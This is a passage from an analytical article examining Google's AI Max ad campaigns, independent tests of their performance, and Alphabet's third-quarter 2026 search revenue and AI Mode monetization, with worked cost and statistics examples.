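Marvin directed her practical advice at retailers, pointing them to six optional fields in their product data. *Explaining product feed* (Rijo, 2026) defines a product feed as a structured file that lists what a retailer sells, with prices, images and stock. For a stroller, useful additions would be the folded size, the weight and whether the wheels have suspension. Google had already introduced "structured conversational attributes" in September to help retailers improve their feeds, according to MediaPost's *Google Agentic Updates Mean Shorter Commerce Timelines* (2026).

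This part of Google's advice is easy to defend. If a parent asks which strollers fit in an overhead bin, Google can't reliably pick one without knowing its folded size. The feed also matters more in AI Mode because advertisers don't write their shopping ads there. *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* (Adam, 2026) explains that Google builds the ads from the feed of product data that the retailer uploads to Google Merchant Center. A shop can therefore influence what these ads contain only through its feed.

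Better data would be useful even if queries were not getting longer. Shoppers care about folded size however long their query is, and retailers send the same kind of file to marketplaces and AI shopping agents. The main drawback is the labour of adding the data and keeping it accurate. Six extra fields mean 240 entries for a shop with 40 products and 240,000 for one with 40,000. A restaurant or a plumber usually has no product feed, so the advice doesn't help them.

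Google presents better data and broader keyword matching as parts of one strategy, but a shop can also fill in the data fields without letting Google broaden its keyword matching. It can accept the case for better data and still want evidence for broader matching.

### Google's claims for AI Max

Google says the typical 14% gain in conversions or conversion value comes at a similar cost per conversion or return on ad spend. On its help page, Google cites its internal data from 2025 and limits the claim to non-retail advertisers. PPC Land reports that Google offers no performance expectations for retail campaigns. Yet the podcast episode's most specific advice was for retailers.

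The word "similar" also matters a good deal. Say that a business gets 100 sales for $5,000, or $50 each. With AI Max it gets 114 sales, and the average cost rises by 5% to $52.50, which most people would call similar. The total bill is now $5,985. The extra 14 sales cost $985 between them, or about $70 each:

cost of each extra sale = ($5,985 − $5,000) ÷ 14 ≈ $70

If the business makes $60 on each sale before advertising costs, it loses about $10 on every extra one. Google takes in $985 more. Google both sells the ads and advises businesses on buying them, and its interests can differ from theirs on these extra sales. It still has an interest in their success, since advertisers who lose money eventually cut their budgets.

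Google's success stories are even less useful as a guide. Think with Google's *How brands use AI Max Search campaigns* describes an A/B experiment at the pet food company Royal Canin in which conversions rose by 263% and the cost of each fell by 73%, with no change in spending. The second figure follows from the first, because getting 3.6 times as many conversions for the same money lowers the cost of each. An A/B experiment is a good design, but companies publicize their best cases. A gain that large probably means the earlier keywords had missed a lot of customers. Broad match could plausibly have reached the example query, "how many times a day to feed a puppy", from the keyword "puppy food".

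### Independent tests

Three sets of results from outside Google are less favorable to AI Max. Smarter Ecommerce, a search marketing company, compared AI Max with other match types in more than 250 retail campaigns. Xavier Mantica, who manages search ads, made a similar comparison over four months. PPC Land covered both in November 2025. The advertising agency Brainlabs ran 23 tests for 16 advertisers over nine months and described them in the Search Engine Land article *What 23 tests reveal about Google AI Max performance*.

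| Test | Comparison | Result for AI Max |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter Ecommerce | AI Max against other match types in the same campaigns | About 35% lower return on ad spend |
| Mantica | Cost per conversion by match type | $100.37, against $52.69 for exact match and $43.97 for phrase match |
| Brainlabs, by campaign | Conversion value from queries that the campaign had never targeted | 7% more |
| Brainlabs, by account | The same, without queries that other campaigns had already reached | About 3% more |

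Smarter Ecommerce's result means that if other match types brought in $4 of sales for every dollar spent, AI Max brought in about $2.60. Mantica found that AI Max cost 128% more than phrase match and 90% more than exact match. PPC Land's summary understates the gap by giving 90% as the difference from phrase match.

Neither comparison shows that AI Max was a mistake, because the match types serve different purposes. In a well-run campaign, exact and phrase keywords already reach the people most likely to buy, and AI Max is used to find other customers, who should cost more to win. Smarter Ecommerce made this point and called its finding unsurprising, although it also said that the data contradict Google's promise of similar efficiency. AI Max accounted for only 5% of spending in the campaigns where it was on.

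Google makes a similar objection. Search Engine Land's *How to tell if Google’s AI Max for search is actually working* summarises an article in which Marvin asks advertisers to stop comparing match types and look at how many more conversions the whole campaign gets. Brainlabs, which is not selling AI Max, agrees that cost by match type is the wrong test. They are right, because the useful comparison is between the same business with and without AI Max.

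But the Brainlabs results show why "the whole campaign" is too narrow. Of the queries that looked new to a campaign, 54% had previously come through another campaign in the same account. AI Max had moved those customers between campaigns. If Google measured its 14% gain within single campaigns and the same proportion applied, the true gain would be about 6%.

Google's recommended experiment can produce this error. *About AI Max experiments* explains that the experiment splits one campaign's traffic into a control group without AI Max and a trial group with it. If the trial group gets a sale that another campaign would have made, the experiment counts it as a gain. To avoid this, an advertiser could turn AI Max on throughout the account in some cities and leave it off in others, then compare total sales.

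Brainlabs's clients were mature advertisers, many of whom already used broad match heavily, so newcomers may gain more than 3%. For its account-level figure, Brainlabs also attributes sales to queries, though some of those buyers might have found the shop without an ad. The agency reports that campaigns using all three AI Max features succeeded 40% more often than those using only the query matching. With 23 tests, that could mean seven successes in ten rather than five, a difference that chance could easily produce.

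Most advertisers could not settle the question with their own test. According to PPC Land, Google told advertisers in 2025 that a campaign needs a budget of at least $50 a day and that a test should run for eight weeks. The minimum test therefore costs $2,800. At $50 per conversion, that buys 56 conversions, or 28 in each group. A true gain of 14% would appear as about 32 conversions against 28, and random variation alone often produces a larger gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 14% gain by the usual statistical standard, an advertiser would need roughly 850 conversions in each group, and for a 3% gain, nearly 18,000. Large retailers can run tests that large, but a local stroller shop has to rely on other people's results.

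### What advertisers can see

An advertiser who lets Google match more freely might reasonably want to inspect the matches. Google labels AI Max traffic in its reports, and one view shows the query with the headline and page the person saw. But Google warns that filtering the search terms report for AI Max can give low numbers, because the filter leaves out queries Google groups as "other search terms". For searches in AI Mode, the listed query may be an approximation.

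Placement is even harder to check because, according to Seer Interactive's *From PMax to AI Max*, Google does not report separately on ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews. An advertiser can therefore find out whether AI Max as a whole made money, but not whether its ads in AI answers did. Seer Interactive still thinks advertisers should prioritize testing these campaign types, especially if they have lost visibility as AI answers spread across the results page.

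On its help page, Google advises advertisers to concentrate on sales and other goals "instead of trying to make every match relevant". This is reasonable economics, because a shop can tolerate some wasted clicks if the campaign as a whole earns enough, and the time it takes to read thousands of search terms might be better spent elsewhere. But Google earns money from the irrelevant clicks too. It also asks advertisers to wait at least two weeks after switching on AI Max before they add negative keywords, which are words that stop an ad from appearing. During those two weeks, the advertiser pays for clicks from whatever searches the software matches to the ad.

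### What AI Mode earns

Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026, published on the day of the podcast, offer some evidence on what AI searches are worth. Queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but revenue from Search and related products rose by only 12%, to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Growth had slowed from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, according to Abu-Fadel's *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (2026).

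The change looks sharper in dollars. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration*, reported second-quarter revenue of $63.27 billion, so third-quarter revenue was only about $80 million higher. The growth rates imply that revenue rose by 4% to 5%, or about $2.5 billion, between the same two quarters a year earlier.

Schindler told investors that one cause of the slowdown was "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", meaning that Google earns less from a search there. He also mentioned currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026), and Southern's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026) likewise treats AI Mode as one reason among several. The Register's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make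 AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), makes lower monetization sound like the only cause. Google did not disclose how much less it earns from an AI Mode search or how much of the slowdown this caused.

Alphabet's shares had fallen 18% since the results when The Information published *How Apple Got Caught Up in Google Search Ads Slowdown*. In early November, Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) argued that AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue and that all but one of the causes Google gave are temporary. Currencies and advertising budgets do go up and down, so AI Mode is the likely lasting problem.

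Low earnings in AI Mode may be less permanent than that suggests, because Google had hardly begun to sell ads there. AI Mode had been available around the world for about a year, but Google had tested ads in it only in the United States and began extending them to other countries on the day of the results. So for the whole third quarter, AI Mode searches outside the United States earned nothing from ads in the answer, however eager the searcher was to buy. If these made up half of all AI Mode searches, the average AI Mode search would earn half as much as a traditional search, even if American searches in AI Mode earned as much as traditional ones.

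Schindler's defence was that most AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google, and so they create more chances to earn money over time. This is important if true, but it seems slightly at odds with the slowdown. Extra queries add to revenue if they earn anything, so AI Mode can reduce revenue only through queries that replace traditional searches.

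An invented example shows how both statements can be right. Imagine 100 traditional searches that earn 10 cents each, or $10 in total. After AI Mode arrives, people move four of them there and also make six new AI Mode queries, each of the ten earning 2 cents. Most AI Mode queries are incremental and total queries have risen by 6%, but revenue has fallen to $9.80. The break-even point follows a simple rule:

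break-even revenue per AI Mode query = traditional revenue per query × share of AI Mode queries that replaced a traditional search

Here the share is 40%, so AI Mode would have to earn 4 cents per query to break even. If most AI Mode queries are incremental, Google can earn more overall even when each one earns only half as much as a traditional search. The rule assumes that the searches people moved to AI Mode were worth as much as the average search. If most of them had little commercial value, the break-even point would be lower.

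Google hasn't said how it determined that most of these queries are incremental. It used a sound method for a similar claim about AI Overviews. The notes to its 2025 announcement describe an experiment in which people who saw AI Overviews did over 10% more searches of the relevant kind than people who didn't, in large markets such as the United States and India. A comparable experiment for AI Mode would make Schindler's statement much more convincing.

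### Queries, clicks and customers

Whether AI search queries are "valuable" depends on who is counting and on the unit.

| Value | How to calculate it | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Per query, to Google | Search revenue ÷ number of queries | Lower in AI Mode than in traditional search, by an undisclosed amount |
| Per click, as a price | Revenue from clicks ÷ number of paid clicks | Up 4% across Google's own sites and apps, with no figure for AI Mode |
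| Per customer, to the advertiser | Profit from the customers an ad brings − cost of the ad | Nothing specific to AI Mode |

In the third quarter, paid clicks rose 8% and cost per click rose 4%. Together, these give growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123), which matches the rise in revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, as Rijo reported from Alphabet's filing, paid clicks rose 11% and cost per click also rose 4%, so clicks must have grown by about 12% or 13% in the first half before slowing to 8%.

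The slowdown came from the number of clicks, while prices kept rising at the same rate. Query growth was speeding up while growth in paid clicks was slowing, so advertisers were getting fewer clicks per query than the earlier trend would have produced. This is consistent with Schindler's account of AI Mode, where there were few ads to click on. The clicks in Alphabet's filing also include those in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so they don't correspond exactly to searches.

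Revenue per query may have risen or fallen, depending on how fast queries grew, which Google has not disclosed. If queries grew by 10%, revenue per query rose by about 2%, but if they grew by 15%, it fell by almost 3%.

Rising prices slightly support Google's claim about value, since advertisers would presumably bid less if clicks had stopped leading to sales. But AI Mode supplies too few of the paid clicks to affect the average price much. If it supplied 2% of them, and these cost half as much as the rest, the average price would drop by only 1%.

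The price of a click also differs from its value to the advertiser. A stroller shop might pay $1 for a click from someone searching for "travel stroller" and 40 cents for one from the parent planning a trip to Rome. Each customer costs $20 if one in 20 of the first group buys, and $40 if one in 100 of the second group does. The cheaper clicks would then be worse value, and Alphabet's accounts wouldn't show it. The reverse is equally possible, since advertisers with no competitors in AI answers yet might get good customers cheaply.

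Schindler argued that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning that the person is still exploring and has not decided what to buy, and said that they let Google capture "new, high-value commercial intent". The parent planning the trip fits that description. If the parent learns from AI Mode that cobblestones need a sturdier stroller, sees the shop's ad, and searches for the shop by name two weeks later, the ad deserves some of the credit, but many advertisers would give all of it to the later search. Ordinary reports may therefore undervalue ads in AI Mode, which is probably Google's best argument for buying them.

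The same delay makes the argument hard to disprove, because anyone can explain disappointing sales by saying that more will come later. Jarboe (2026), in *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel*, advises advertisers to protect their existing budgets while they test whether reaching people this early through the new placements pays. A proper test would withhold the ads from some people or regions at random and count everyone's purchases for several weeks, regardless of which ad came last. But without separate controls and reports for AI Mode, advertisers can run that test only on AI Max or broad match as a whole, where ordinary searches probably supply most of the sales.
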